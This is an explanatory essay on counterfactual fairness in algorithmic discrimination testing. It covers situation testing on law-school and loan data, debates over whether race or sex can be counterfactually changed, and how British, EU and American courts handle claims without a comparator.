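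Whether a whole institution passes the test can depend on which routes are treated as fair. Women who applied to graduate school at Berkeley in 1973 had a lower admission rate than men, largely because more of them applied to departments that rejected most applicants. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that, if no hidden factor influences both sex and the other variables, a counterfactually fair admissions process must admit men and women at equal rates. Berkeley would therefore fail the original test even if every department had treated men and women identically. It could pass a path-specific test that accepts the choice of department as a fair route, but someone who thinks women were steered away from the less competitive departments would not accept that route as fair.

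### Finding comparators among past decisions

A tester may have a file of past decisions and no program to rerun, and will then need to find comparators among real people. The all-else-equal comparator is someone of the other sex with nearly the same record. For the adjusted comparator, Alvarez and Ruggieri, in the October 2025 version of their paper, propose adjusting the complainant first. If *g* is the model that produces her counterfactual record, the comparator must satisfy

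*d*(*g*(*x*, *a*), *x*′) ≤ *ε*

which is the ordinary measure of distance applied to her adjusted record. For the applicant, *g* turns 8 years and an association into 10 years and no association, and the tester looks for men close to that.

They suggest that the right comparator may depend on how the attribute relates to what the decision-maker is judging. When orchestras auditioned musicians behind a screen, the panel could judge only how they played, which ought not to depend on sex, so an all-else-equal comparator may be enough. But when names are removed from CVs, the schools and extracurricular activities listed still partly reflect race and sex. They think an adjusted comparator may be better in such cases.

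Situation testing uses the all-else-equal comparator. It began as a legal tool, in which an organisation sends people with matching backgrounds but different protected attributes to the same employer or landlord. Computer scientists later adapted it for files of past decisions:

1. Take a complainant, say a woman, and find the *k* women whose records are closest to hers.
2. Find the *k* men whose records are closest to hers.
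3. Subtract the men's rejection rate from the women's. Flag the case if the result is above zero, or above some other tolerance.

Counterfactual situation testing changes only the second step. It generates the complainant's counterfactual record from a causal model and finds the *k* men closest to that record. The women in the first group therefore resemble her actual record, and the men resemble her counterfactual one. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) describes the method in detail.

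Alvarez and Ruggieri ran both methods on the law-school survey, using a model in which race and sex affect earlier grades and LSAT scores. They tested every non-white person against white people, and then every woman against men.

| Neighbours (*k*) | Race: situation testing | Race: counterfactual version | Sex: situation testing | Sex: counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **25** | 40 | 296 | 117 | 106 |
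| **100** | 64 | 400 | 258 | 296 |
| **500** | 108 | 605 | 492 | 605 |

Alvarez and Ruggieri describe a 95 percent significance test, but the counts for 100 neighbours match the untested counts in their *Counterfactual Situation Testing*. After the test, the two race counts fall to 47 and 391, and the two sex counts fall to 124 and 221.

No law school made these decisions. Alvarez and Ruggieri invented the admission rule, which accepts anyone for whom

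0.6 × grade average + 0.4 × LSAT > 20.8

The threshold comes from the typical entrance scores of a leading law school. The rule gives more weight to grades, but LSAT scores almost entirely determine who is accepted because they run up to 48, while grades run up to 4. Someone with perfect grades needs an LSAT score of about 46, and someone with an average of 3.0 needs about 47.5. The rule accepts 505 of the 21,790 people.

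The rule uses neither race nor sex, so a perfect all-else-equal comparator would always get the same decision as the complainant, and all of situation testing's flags come from imperfect matches. One LSAT point counts as much as two-thirds of a grade point under the rule, so near the threshold a white "neighbour" with a slightly higher LSAT score may get in where the complainant does not. Larger neighbourhoods contain worse matches. With 500 neighbours, the comparison includes about one in seven of all the non-white people in the survey. If *k* grew until it included everyone, the result would be the raw gap between the groups' rejection rates, which statisticians usually try to explain with regressions.

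Because the rule is selective, for most people all the neighbours in both groups fail, so there is no difference to flag. The counterfactual version looks for white comparators at higher scores, where more people pass. The 296 cases it flags therefore show that the rule carries over a disadvantage that the causal model attributes to race. In EU law, that would be a reason to investigate indirect discrimination, though the school could still try to justify its rule.

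The results for sex differ because the model has little to adjust. Kusner and colleagues found only a very weak link from sex to grades and LSAT scores in the same survey. The two methods therefore search among nearly the same men, and which one flags more cases at *k* = 25 may be little more than chance.

The causal model also makes a large difference when attributes combine. With 15 neighbours, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* found 8 non-white women whom the rule disadvantaged both as non-white people and, in a separate test, as women. It found 130 when it treated being a non-white woman as a single attribute. A legal system that recognises only two separate claims would miss most of these cases.

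The researchers also claim that a program can be counterfactually fair to someone and still discriminate against her. They simulated 5,000 loan applicants and a bank that lends if salary plus five times the account balance exceeds $225,000. Their method flagged 420 women when it used 15 neighbours and counted each woman and her counterfactual among them. In 44 of these cases, the bank would have made the same decision about the woman and her counterfactual. Typically it had accepted both, but had rejected several women with records similar to hers and none of the men with records similar to the counterfactual's.

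Alvarez and Ruggieri respond to doubts about such cases by arguing that courts want evidence of a pattern, much as you would toss a coin many times to see whether it is fair. But the simulated bank always gives the same answer to the same application, so the neighbours are evidence about other women, and it is odd to say that the bank discriminated against someone who got her loan. Neighbours are more useful when a person made the decision or the program is unavailable, because nobody can then repeat the decision.

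### Different models that fit the same data

The applicant's 128 depends on the assumption that every woman lost exactly 2 years, but the data show only that women have 2 years less on average. In 2017 Kusner and colleagues acknowledged that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and that even experiments on every variable could not distinguish them.

One of them later gave a simple demonstration in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024). Adapted to this example, suppose that men's experience averages 10 years and women's 8, both following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3. Let *ρ* be the correlation between the experience a person would have as a woman and the experience the same person would have as a man. A woman with *x* years would, as a man, have on average

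10 + *ρ*(*x* − 8)

years, with a standard deviation of 3√(1 − *ρ*²). If *ρ* = 1, every woman lost exactly 2 years. If *ρ* = 0.5, the applicant would still have had 10 years on average, but her chance of reaching the cut-off of 120 as a man would be about 73 percent and no longer certain. A woman with 14 years would have had 16 as a man if *ρ* = 1, but on average only 13 if *ρ* = 0.5. On that second model, being a woman probably helped her career.

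Nobody lives both lives, so nobody can measure *ρ*. Even randomly assigning people's sex would reveal only the two separate distributions.

One reply is to add assumptions that are easier to defend than a precise equation. Silva considers an applicant whose disability halves the time she can study, but who has the same grades as a non-disabled applicant. Critics had objected that a causal model might treat her as merely average without the disability. Silva answers that the modeller can assume that nobody's grades would be worse without it. Her grades would then be at least as good as the non-disabled applicant's, and a sensible fair score would rank her at least as high. Likewise, assuming that no woman would have had less experience as a man rules out the strange result for the woman with 14 years of experience.

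Another reply is to test several models. Kusner and colleagues point to a method that makes a prediction approximately fair under several competing models at once, and Silva favours reporting the range of counterfactuals that the data allow. Comparing only averages would also avoid the problem, since an experiment could in principle establish whether sex affects the average prediction. Kusner and colleagues reject this because a program that strongly favoured half of the people affected and strongly disfavoured the other half would pass. That is a good reason, but the individual counterfactual is still just as hard to know. A tester can say with some confidence how much being a woman hurt applicants on average, but should give a range for any one applicant.

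### Hidden causes

Most of these calculations also assume that no unobserved factor influences two or more of the variables. Alvarez and Ruggieri call this assumption "particularly deceitful" because it is hard to test, and a hidden cause is hard to account for.

Selection can have a similar effect. If women with career breaks expect rejection and do not apply, the women who do apply will have more experience than women in general, and a model fitted to applicants will understate how much being a woman reduces experience. The law-school experiment has this problem too. Its 21,790 "applicants" had all been admitted to a law school, so the data leave out everyone who was rejected everywhere. The effect of race on LSAT scores among admitted students may differ from its effect among everyone who applied.

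A tester can check how large an error in the estimate would change the verdict. Without the association, the applicant scores 118 plus 5 points for every year she lost because of her sex. At a cut-off of 115, the comparator passes whatever the loss was. At 120, the comparator passes if the loss was at least 0.4 years, so an error of a year in the estimate would not matter. At 127, the loss must be at least 1.8 years, and an error of a year would matter. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, mention a 2020 study that does a more general version of this check by allowing the background factors to be correlated and examining how much the result depends on that correlation.

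Path-specific verdicts are easier to get wrong. In the simulated loans, salary influences the account balance. If unrecorded family wealth raised both, a modeller would overestimate how much of the gap in balances came through salary. In a simple linear model the total adjustment could still be right, but anyone who treated the salary route as fair would excuse too much of the gap.

### Is it only demographic parity?

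Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group, so that, for example, men and women pass at the same rate. A tester can check this without a causal model, so if counterfactual fairness were equivalent to demographic parity, the steps above would be unnecessary.

Rosenblatt and Witter argue that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity. They first prove that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity. The background factors are independent of the protected attribute, so if that attribute is sex, they have the same distribution among men and women. A prediction that depends only on those factors must then also have the same distribution in both groups.

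For the converse they start with any predictor that satisfies parity, and define each person's background factor to be that person's prediction. The factor is independent of the attribute, because parity says so. The new predictor simply outputs the factor, so changing the attribute changes nothing, and it is counterfactually fair. They also tested simple methods that rescale predictions within each group so that the groups match, for instance

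*ŷ* = *μ* + *σ*(*ȳ* − *μ*ₐ) / *σ*ₐ

where *ȳ* is the original prediction, *μ* and *σ* are the overall mean and standard deviation, and *μ*ₐ and *σ*ₐ are those of the person's own group. Two such methods did better than three existing ones for counterfactual fairness on accuracy, fairness and speed, and they kept people in the same order within each group.

Silva accepts the first proof for the simplest kind of causal model but rejects the second, which treats a prediction as a background factor. A background factor is supposed to be a real cause of someone's record. Once the causal model is fixed, parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness. Suppose the employer scores applicants by comparing their experience with that of others of the same sex, so that men and women have identical distributions of scores. The applicant, with 8 years, is exactly average among women. If *ρ* = 1, she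 would have been exactly average among men had she been a man, so the score is counterfactually fair. If *ρ* = 0.5, she might well have been above or below the male average, so the score is not counterfactually fair.

Rosenblatt and Witter anticipated much of this. They acknowledge an earlier theorem that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness when the causal model is given in advance, but say that in their setting they may choose the model. The two sides disagree mainly about whether the causal model is a claim about the world or a device that the analyst may construct. In a discrimination case the model has to describe the world, because the complainant is asking what would really have happened to her. Silva also objects that one of the supposed methods for counterfactual fairness in the experiments dropped only the protected attributes, while the 2017 method it was meant to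 represent drops everything those attributes affect.

Even the first proof has limits, because counterfactual fairness lets a program use facts that are associated with the protected attribute but not caused by it. A person's birthplace may be strongly associated with race without being an effect of it, so a program that uses birthplace could be counterfactually fair while passing very different shares of each racial group. Kusner and colleagues thought that anyone troubled by such a result should probably protect more attributes. For example, if race is protected, the mother's race should be too.

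The proof is still useful to a tester. In the simple case, different pass rates for men and women are enough to show that a program is not counterfactually fair, but equal pass rates do not establish that it is fair.

### When a fair prediction does harm

Nilforoshan and colleagues (2022), whose work Rosenblatt and Witter discuss, warn that policies satisfying causal definitions of fairness can have bad consequences. Using college admissions as their main example, they argue that there is almost always an alternative that everyone who values both academic preparation and diversity would prefer to such a policy.

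This can happen with the scoring program. Suppose the employer complies with counterfactual fairness by using only the test result, and hires 60 men and 40 women. It could hire the same number of each by ranking each sex separately on the test and experience together, and its staff would be more capable. Using the estimated background factors instead of the test alone would keep some of the information about experience, which would reduce the loss in capability but might not eliminate it.

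Silva responds to such objections that counterfactual fairness constrains predictions, and that a decision can take other aims into account. A college can predict grades fairly and then decide how many students to admit from each background. But if an employer ranked men and women separately, a rejected man could still claim direct discrimination.

Another objection, which Silva considers more fundamental than the technical ones, is that unfair disadvantages may continue after the decision. Suppose local customers are prejudiced against a business owner because of her ethnic background, which makes her business more likely to fail. A counterfactually fair prediction of default leaves out the effect of this prejudice, so the bank lends to her. Because the prejudice continues, she may end up in debt. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) likewise observes that removing information about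 unfair events from a prediction addresses the injustice only indirectly, and looks instead for interventions that would improve people's actual outcomes.

Silva thinks a bank should not conclude that it must refuse the loan, because that assumes the borrower has to bear nearly all the cost of failure. Governments or charities could guarantee part of the loan, and a university could make it easy for a struggling student to transfer to a course that suits them better. Similarly, the woman whom the fair program credits with 10 years of experience has worked for only 8, so an employer that hires her on a score of 128 may need to train her in what she would have learned in the other two.

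## Whether race or sex can be switched at all

A tester who changes a name on a CV, or calculates the career a woman would have had as a man, wants to know what would have happened if a particular person had been of another race or sex. Courts also ask this question. In *Carson v Bethlehem Steel*, an American case quoted in Phenomenal World (2019), the court asked whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Judea Pearl cites that sentence to support his causal theory of discrimination. Some statisticians, lawyers and philosophers think the question has no definite answer, or even no clear meaning.

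Their arguments are easier to judge against a single (invented) CV. Jamal Robinson applies for a job with a degree from Howard University, a historically black university in Washington, D.C., and a program gives his CV 60 points out of 100. To test the program for race discrimination, somebody has to write the same CV for a white applicant. Changing the name to Greg produces a white Howard graduate, of whom there are few. Changing the university as well, say to Georgetown in the same city, gives Greg a more typical history for a white graduate but also a different education, from a more selective university. Suppose the program scores the four possible CVs like this:

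| | Howard degree | Georgetown degree |
|---|---|---|
| **Jamal** | 60 | 66 |
| **Greg** | 68 | 70 |

Race cost Robinson 8 points if his comparator went to Howard and 10 if his comparator went to Georgetown.

### No causation without manipulation

The statistician Paul Holland made the best-known objection in 1986. He worked in a tradition that defines the effect of a treatment on a unit *u*, such as a patient, as

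*Y*₁(*u*) − *Y*₀(*u*)

which is the outcome the unit would have with the treatment minus the outcome the same unit would have without it. Applied to race, his argument runs as follows:

1. Something can be a cause only if the same unit could either receive it or go without it.
2. Nobody can give a person a race or withhold one, and anyone whose race was different would no longer be the same unit.
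3. So race does not cause the way people are treated. Statisticians can report only that race and treatment go together across a population.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, quotes Paul Holland's view that an attribute "cannot be a cause in an experiment", and the slogan he shared with fellow statistician Donald Rubin, "no causation without manipulation". She also describes a related problem with timing. A doctor testing a drug can match patients on their condition before they took it, but should not match them on its consequences, because that would hide part of the drug's effect. Robinson, a job applicant, has been black since birth, so his schooling, degree and work history all came later. Matching on them may hide some of the effects of race on him, most of which had happened before this employer saw his CV.

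Holland's first premise is plausible only if "could" means "could in principle". Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, points out that no ethics board would let researchers make people smoke, but everybody understands what the experiment would be. He also thinks it is a distraction to ask whether a white Robinson would still be Robinson, because what matters is whether Robinson's race can vary while his other properties stay the same.

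Sometimes the problem is that there are too many ways to change someone's race. The philosopher Alexandre Marcellesi imagined altering a foetus's genes so that the child would belong to another race in the biological sense. Even if doctors could do this, the child might grow up to be a man who never applied for the job, and Robinson's question is not about that man.

### The same words on a different CV

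Kohler-Hausmann thinks testers can get round the practical limits. Her title refers to a television sketch from 1984 in which the comedian Eddie Murphy puts on white make-up and a shopkeeper gives him a newspaper for nothing. She objects to the idea that the disguise produces the same man with one trait changed:

1. A test of the effect of race alone needs two candidates who are identical in every relevant way except race.
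2. Race is a social position, which slavery, segregation and immigration law helped to create, and it affects what people take someone's other traits to mean.
3. So changing a candidate's race also changes what the rest of the application means, and no two candidates are identical except for race.

In her example, a researcher wants to show an employer a black and a white applicant with equal schooling, so the researcher gives each a high school diploma. Segregation and neglect have left black neighbourhoods with worse schools on average, and an employer who knows this may value the two diplomas differently. The researcher could give the black applicant a diploma from a well-known white school, but the employer may then make assumptions about how he got in. An integrated school is not a neutral choice either if the city has hardly any.

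Howard is even harder to hold constant. For a black student it is an ordinary choice with a long tradition, while someone reading Greg's CV may wonder why he went there. In the table, swapping Howard for Georgetown adds 6 points for Jamal and only 2 for Greg, so the same line affects the two CVs differently.

A tester can accept all this and still run the test by deciding that "the same CV" means the same words. Whatever the employer reads into those words is then part of how the employer treats the applicant. An employer who discounts a diploma because its holder is black is doing what the test is meant to detect, even if the discount reflects a true average, as the pension contributions in *Manhart* did. An effect is also still an effect if its size depends on something else, as when a drug helps young patients more than old ones.

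Kohler-Hausmann agrees that studies with matched applicants can provide evidence of discrimination, but disagrees about why. She thinks they persuade people because most people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same answer whatever their race. She imagines a man and a woman who apply for jobs with identical CVs and in identical skirts. If employers make the man fewer offers, the test has found a difference, but whether that difference is sex discrimination depends on what one thinks employers may expect men and women to wear.

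### Parts of a category or effects of it

The timing problem assumes that Robinson's race came first and influenced his degree. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, deny that the two are separate enough for this. They discuss the Berkeley admissions figures, in which the university accepted 44 percent of men and 35 percent of women. A causal model of these figures has one equation for the department a person applies to, *D*, and one for admission, *A*, where *S* is sex:

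*D* = *f*(*S*)

*A* = *g*(*S*, *D*)

To find the direct effect of sex, the modeller sets everyone's department to mathematics, say, and compares the men with the women. This works only if the equations are modular, which means that one can change either of them without disturbing the other. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, who go on to reject the argument, state it in terms of race:

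1. An employer directly discriminates by race only if race causes the worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if its effects are modular.
3. Race is a social construction, so its effects are not modular.
4. Therefore causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explain the third premise by comparing race and sex with religion. Mass is part of what Catholicism is, rather than a separate cause or effect of it. If all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass for a Saturday service at a synagogue, the religion itself would have changed, but a modular diagram would show the same category, "Catholic", with one arrow changed. They think the expectation that men do mathematics is likewise part of what it is to be a man in our society. If men and women applied to mathematics in equal numbers, sex would mean something else, and its effect on admissions in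 that world would be a poor guide to discrimination in ours.

On this view, a causal diagram with an arrow from Robinson's race to his university misdescribes both, because Howard's history as a university for black students is part of what being black means in American education.

The argument is strongest against models of a whole society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann allow that someone can tell an employer that a particular candidate is a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and observe the response. Similarly, a tester who puts Greg's name above a Howard degree changes one document without changing what Howard means. The argument also depends on a broad view of what makes up a person's race. Mossé and colleagues explain that some constructionists base race only on appearance and ancestry, so they would not count a degree as part of it. Others include social circumstances, culture and experience.

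That disagreement can decide a case. Suppose an employer throws away every CV that lists Howard. If a degree from Howard is not part of Robinson's race, his white counterpart also went there, and the employer would have rejected him too. If it is part of his race, the white counterpart went somewhere else and got an interview. The philosopher Robin Dembroff, with Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, made this point in 2020 about the but-for test and sexual orientation, the issue in *Bostock*. Weinberger, who defends causal tests in general, argues that choosing between the two counterfactuals requires deciding what belongs to the category of sex and why the law protects it.

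Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, want developers to state their theory of race before they use race in a counterfactual. They consider three theories. If race is a biological trait, one can imagine changing it and keeping the rest of the person the same, but science has discredited that view. If races do not exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a social construction, they think it probably cannot vary separately from the injustices that make the category meaningful. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may commit its users to the biological theory.

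This conclusion comes too quickly. Kasirzadeh and Smart describe counterfactual fairness as keeping everything about a person fixed except race, whereas Kusner and colleagues recompute whatever race affects. Kasirzadeh and Smart also do little to show that a social construction cannot vary. Their practical advice is better than their argument for it. They list questions for developers to answer, such as whom to consult about what race is, what makes one imagined world more similar to ours than another, and whether the verdict changes under a different method. To answer them, somebody testing the program on Robinson's CV would at least have to write down whether Howard counts as part of his race.

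### Changing what the decision-maker sees

In 2011 Rubin and the legal scholar James Greiner proposed a way around the manipulation problem. They treat the decision-maker as the unit and the applicant's perceived race as the treatment, which begins when the decision-maker first perceives it. A recruiter can receive a CV from either Jamal or Greg, even though nobody can make Robinson white. They count whatever happened to the applicant earlier as settled, so the tester may hold it constant. Greiner and Rubin admit that their approach requires a willingness to "exonerate the decider from responsibility for prior events".

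Kohler-Hausmann answers that some decisions have no such first moment. Police commanders who decide where to send patrols always know the racial make-up of the neighbourhoods. She also thinks that no two candidates are identical except for race, and for the same reason she doubts that a recruiter can perceive them that way. Weinberger finds the proposal needlessly fussy, since researchers can detect discrimination in a study of callbacks without knowing how many people sat on the hiring committee or when they noticed the name. Kasirzadeh and Smart think the proposal only moves the problem, because people disagree about what they perceive when they perceive race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) question whether an effect of perceived race is the same thing as disparate treatment.

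Much of this matters less if the decision-maker is a program that reads one CV at a time. Holland's definition fits a program better than it fits a person, because the program is the unit and the treatment begins when the tester submits the CV. The tester can also submit both CVs to the same version and observe both outcomes, which no one can do with a patient and a drug.

Whether a program perceives race is less clear, since the tester knows only that it received a name. But Karvonen and Marks edited a language model's internal representation of race without changing the CV, which nobody could do to a recruiter.

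The political scientists Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 treating race as a "bundle of sticks", made up of elements such as name, dialect and neighbourhood. A researcher can change one element without claiming to have changed race as a whole. A tester would then report the effects of Robinson's name and his university separately.

Kohler-Hausmann replies that one component of race may have a different effect once the others have changed. The invented scores illustrate her point, because the name is worth 8 points next to Howard but only 4 next to Georgetown. But the tester found this by testing every combination of components, so it seems a reason to run more tests rather than give up on them.

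Weinberger thinks the metaphor leaves out why researchers choose the names they do. Bertrand and Mullainathan, for example, left out Maurice and Jerome because survey respondents did not recognise them as African American names, although birth records showed that they were disproportionately given to African Americans. Weinberger treats a name as a signal of race, not a part of it. If *C* is the category, *S* the signal and *Y* the outcome, the tester sets *S* to the value it would normally have if *C* were different, and observes *Y*.

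He compares this with testing whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher can list an original as a forgery and see what people offer. Authenticity affects the price only because of how a society values art, but it is still distinct from the catalogue description. So race could be a social construction and still be distinct from the names and other signs by which people recognise it.

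Some studies do not need to alter the signal. Grogger and Ridgeway compared the races of drivers police stopped by day and by night, assuming that officers cannot see who is driving in the dark. A larger racial disparity in daylight would suggest that officers were using race.

Weinberger's method suits names because the tester has a fair idea of what sort of name Robinson would have had if he were white. Howard University, like the analyst's rugby club, has no such obvious replacement, and it is part of Robinson's education as well as a signal of his race. Weinberger accepts that what counts as a signal of race is partly a sociological and normative question, so the causal test cannot settle it.

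He calls one consequence of his account potentially controversial. If an employer rejects a white applicant in the mistaken belief that he is black, the account does not count this as racial discrimination. British law does, because it covers people who are treated worse for a characteristic that someone wrongly thinks they have.

### When different signals give different answers

Mossé and colleagues try to answer the modularity objection while still holding that race itself is a cause. They imagine a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson object both because it is crimson and because it is red. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, so the two colour variables are not modular. That would be a problem if they were in the same model, but one can put them in two models, one more detailed than the other, and state which shades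 count as red. Similarly, race can be a general description of more detailed facts such as appearance, ancestry and social circumstances. Changing someone's race then means changing some of those facts.

This gives a single answer only if different ways of making the same general change have the same effect, which Mossé and colleagues call causal consistency. The bird must stop pecking whether the new object is turquoise or cyan. In a study with two CVs that differ only in the name, the researchers are assuming that

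P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(CV₁)) − P(callback | do(CV₂))

where "do" means that somebody sets the variable to that value. The left side is the effect of race, the right side is the effect of swapping the CVs, and the equals sign depends on consistency.

Changing only Robinson's name raises his score by 8 points, and changing both his name and his university raises it by 10. Mossé and colleagues allow for approximate consistency, where almost all the individual effects are very close to their average, and 8 and 10 may be close enough on a 100-point scale. But with an interview cutoff of 69 points, Greg gets an interview if his degree is from Georgetown but not if it is from Howard.

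Real language models can be less consistent than this, as Tonneau and colleagues found when they compared names with dialect. For those models, it makes little sense to speak of a single effect of the user being black.

A tester can measure the effect of a particular signal, such as a name. The program that scored Robinson adds 8 points when the name changes from Jamal to Greg and the Howard degree stays the same. Anyone with the program can check this, and the result does not depend on a theory of race. Holland's argument does not apply, because the tester changed the name. Such a theory does matter when the tester calls those 8 points an effect of race, or claims that Robinson would have scored 68 if he had been white. The objections are a good reason to doubt that one correct score exists for a white Robinson.

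### Changing the rest of the life as well

Alvarez and Ruggieri present their adjusted comparator as a response to Kohler-Hausmann. They agree with her that the all-else-equal comparator ignores how race affects the rest of a person's life, so they also adjust the attributes that race affects. They disagree with her opposition to causal models and object that she offers no alternative. Under their approach, Robinson's comparator need not have gone to Howard.

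This addresses the complaint that a test keeps too much the same. But it relies more heavily on the kind of model Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to, because it needs an equation relating race to university, which a tester who only swaps names can do without.

Counting only some of the causal routes does not avoid the problem either. A follow-up essay in Phenomenal World points out that the modeller still switches race from black to white at the top of a diagram and follows the effects down. Kohler-Hausmann argues that to make two candidates truly equal, the researcher would have to undo the consequences of a racial order within a single encounter, which would require knowing a great deal of history.

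The adjusted comparator is easier to defend as a standard than as a description of the man Robinson would have been. Alvarez and Ruggieri say that choosing a comparator sets a target for equality. An employer might decide that a Howard degree should count for as much as a Georgetown degree with the same grades, because segregation helped sort students between the two schools. People can argue about whether that is fair without first agreeing on what Robinson's life would otherwise have been.

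### Whether a difference is enough

Loi, Nappo and Viganò (2023) defend a more modest use of counterfactuals in *How I Would have been Differently Treated*. They hold that a process discriminates against someone only if the person would have had a different probability of receiving the same treatment in a nearby world where they belonged to another socially salient group. They consider this condition necessary but not sufficient for wrongful discrimination.

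A decision is not necessarily unfair just because it would have been different if the person's race or ethnicity were different. For example, Simon, who is not Hispanic and never studied Spanish, fails a language test for a job that requires fluent Spanish. He would have passed if he had been Hispanic, but the company has not treated him unfairly.

In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, an expert for the plaintiffs estimated that an Asian American man with a 25 percent chance of admission would have had more than a 36 percent chance if Harvard had treated him as white, and more than a 95 percent chance if it had treated him as African American. Kohler-Hausmann similarly argues that even if this estimate is correct, one still has to ask whether Harvard wronged him. The Supreme Court ruled against Harvard in 2023, but the dissenting justices disagreed with the majority about what equality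 requires.

The condition is more useful for ruling claims out. Loi and colleagues imagine a country where only age predicts whether prisoners reoffend, and where the men and women in prison differ in age but not because of their sex. An algorithm that uses age will release the two sexes at different rates, but it does not discriminate against any particular woman, because she would have been the same age if she had been a man. A company does discriminate if it installs machines that only people over 1.75 metres tall can operate, since most women would have been taller if they had been men. These verdicts depend on knowing what sex causes. Its effect on height is fairly clear, but the effect of race on a choice of university is much less clear. If the program marked down applicants from Howard and ignored names, whether Robinson met the condition would depend on where he would have studied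 if he had been of another race.

Discrimination probably does not always require a difference in the decision, either. The American employment statute, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann quote, forbids an employer to let race be "a motivating factor" even if other factors also motivated the decision. Suppose a manager rejects Robinson partly because he is black and partly because he lacks a required licence. The manager would have rejected a white applicant without the licence too, so race made no difference. The employer has still broken the law, although the court may not award damages.

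## How courts decide claims without a comparator

A court can often decide a case like Robinson's without working out who he would have been as a white man. A complainant has to show that the protected attribute was a reason for the treatment, and a comparator is only one kind of evidence for that. Courts have also relied on remarks, statistics and a defendant's failure to explain the treatment, and some treatment is discriminatory by its nature.

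Goldberg argues that American judges too rarely use alternatives to comparators, and that sound claims fail as a result. Wendy Norville, a black nurse with a disability, complained that her hospital had adapted the jobs of two disabled white nurses but refused to adapt hers. She lost because she could not persuade the court that the white nurses worked under the same standards for performance reviews and discipline, which seem to have little to do with whether a hospital can adapt a job. In another case, a court rejected a sex discrimination claim because the supervisor was vulgar to men and women alike.

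Goldberg thinks judges like comparators because comparing employees looks like an empirical test, which spares judges from giving a subjective opinion of what happened in a workplace. She cites research finding that appeal courts overturned 42 percent of employees' trial victories and fewer than 8 percent of employers'. Those figures cover employment discrimination cases in general, so they do not show that the use of comparators caused the difference.

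### How the burden of proof shifts

A complainant rarely has to prove everything. Once she has a prima facie case, the defendant must respond. American courts mostly follow a procedure from *McDonnell Douglas v Green* (1973):

1. The complainant presents a prima facie case. In a hiring claim she usually shows that she belongs to a protected group, that she was qualified, and that the employer rejected her and kept looking or hired someone outside the group.
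2. The employer gives a lawful reason. It does not have to prove that this was the real reason.
3. The complainant must persuade the court that the stated reason is a pretext for discrimination.

In EU and British law, once the complainant proves facts from which a court could presume discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the defendant, which must prove that it did not discriminate. If the evidence is evenly balanced at the end, the complainant therefore wins, whereas in the United States the complainant would lose.

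Suppose the analyst has a prima facie case, and the employer replies that the program scored her 2 and recruiters read only applications that scored 4 or more. An American court would probably accept this as a reason, and she would then have to show that it was a pretext. In Britain or the EU, the employer would have to prove that her sex did not influence the score, and an employer that bought the program may not know whether it did.

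Claimants without a comparator can find it hard to prove facts that point to discrimination. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a Nigerian-born postman had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs with his employer. Royal Mail did not call the people who rejected him to testify. The UK Supreme Court held that he still had to prove facts that pointed to race, and that the absence of those witnesses did not make up for a lack of such facts. A rejected applicant who can prove only that she is a woman and that a program scored her badly is in much the same position.

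### Treatment that only women can receive

In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch youth training centre turned down Elisabeth Dekker because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover the cost of her absence. Its selection committee had considered her the most suitable candidate. The European Court of Justice held that the refusal was direct sex discrimination even though no man had applied, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. The court also held that the cost of her absence did not excuse the refusal.

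British courts were slower to give up the comparison. Campbell and Smith (2015), in *Direct Discrimination without a Comparator*, recount that judges at first rejected pregnancy claims because men cannot be pregnant, and later compared the woman with a sick man. An air cargo company hired Carole Webb to cover a colleague's maternity leave, then dismissed her when she turned out to be pregnant too. The British courts compared her with a sick man and rejected her claim. In *Webb v EMO Air Cargo* (1994), the European court rejected that comparison because pregnancy is not an illness. Under section 18 of the Equality Act, a British employer now discriminates if it treats a woman "unfavourably" because of her pregnancy or maternity leave, and she needs no comparator.

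The reasoning in *Dekker* depends on the fact that only women can become pregnant, so no comparator is needed to show that unfavourable treatment because of pregnancy is based on sex. The court limited this reasoning on the same day in *Hertz* (1990), where an employer had dismissed a woman for long absences after her maternity leave, caused by an illness that began with her pregnancy. The court held that because both sexes fall ill, the right question was whether the employer would have dismissed a man who had been absent as long.

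American law still requires a comparison, because the Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978 tells employers to treat pregnant workers the same as others "similar in their ability or inability to work". Peggy Young, a UPS driver, could not lift heavy parcels while pregnant. UPS gave lighter work to drivers who had been injured at work, had certain disabilities or had lost their driving certification, but not to her. In *Young v UPS* (2015) the Supreme Court rejected both her argument that better treatment of any one group was enough to prove her claim and UPS's argument that a neutral rule was enough to defeat it. She could take her case to a jury if UPS's policies put a significant burden on pregnant workers and its reasons were not strong enough to justify that burden.

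Waldman uses the case in *Compared to What* (2021) to show two weaknesses of comparison. A defendant can nearly always find some difference between the complainant and the comparator. And if an employer refuses lighter work to everyone, comparison suggests that there is no sex discrimination, though only women get pregnant. Since 2023 the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act has required American employers to make reasonable adjustments for pregnant workers, whatever they do for others.

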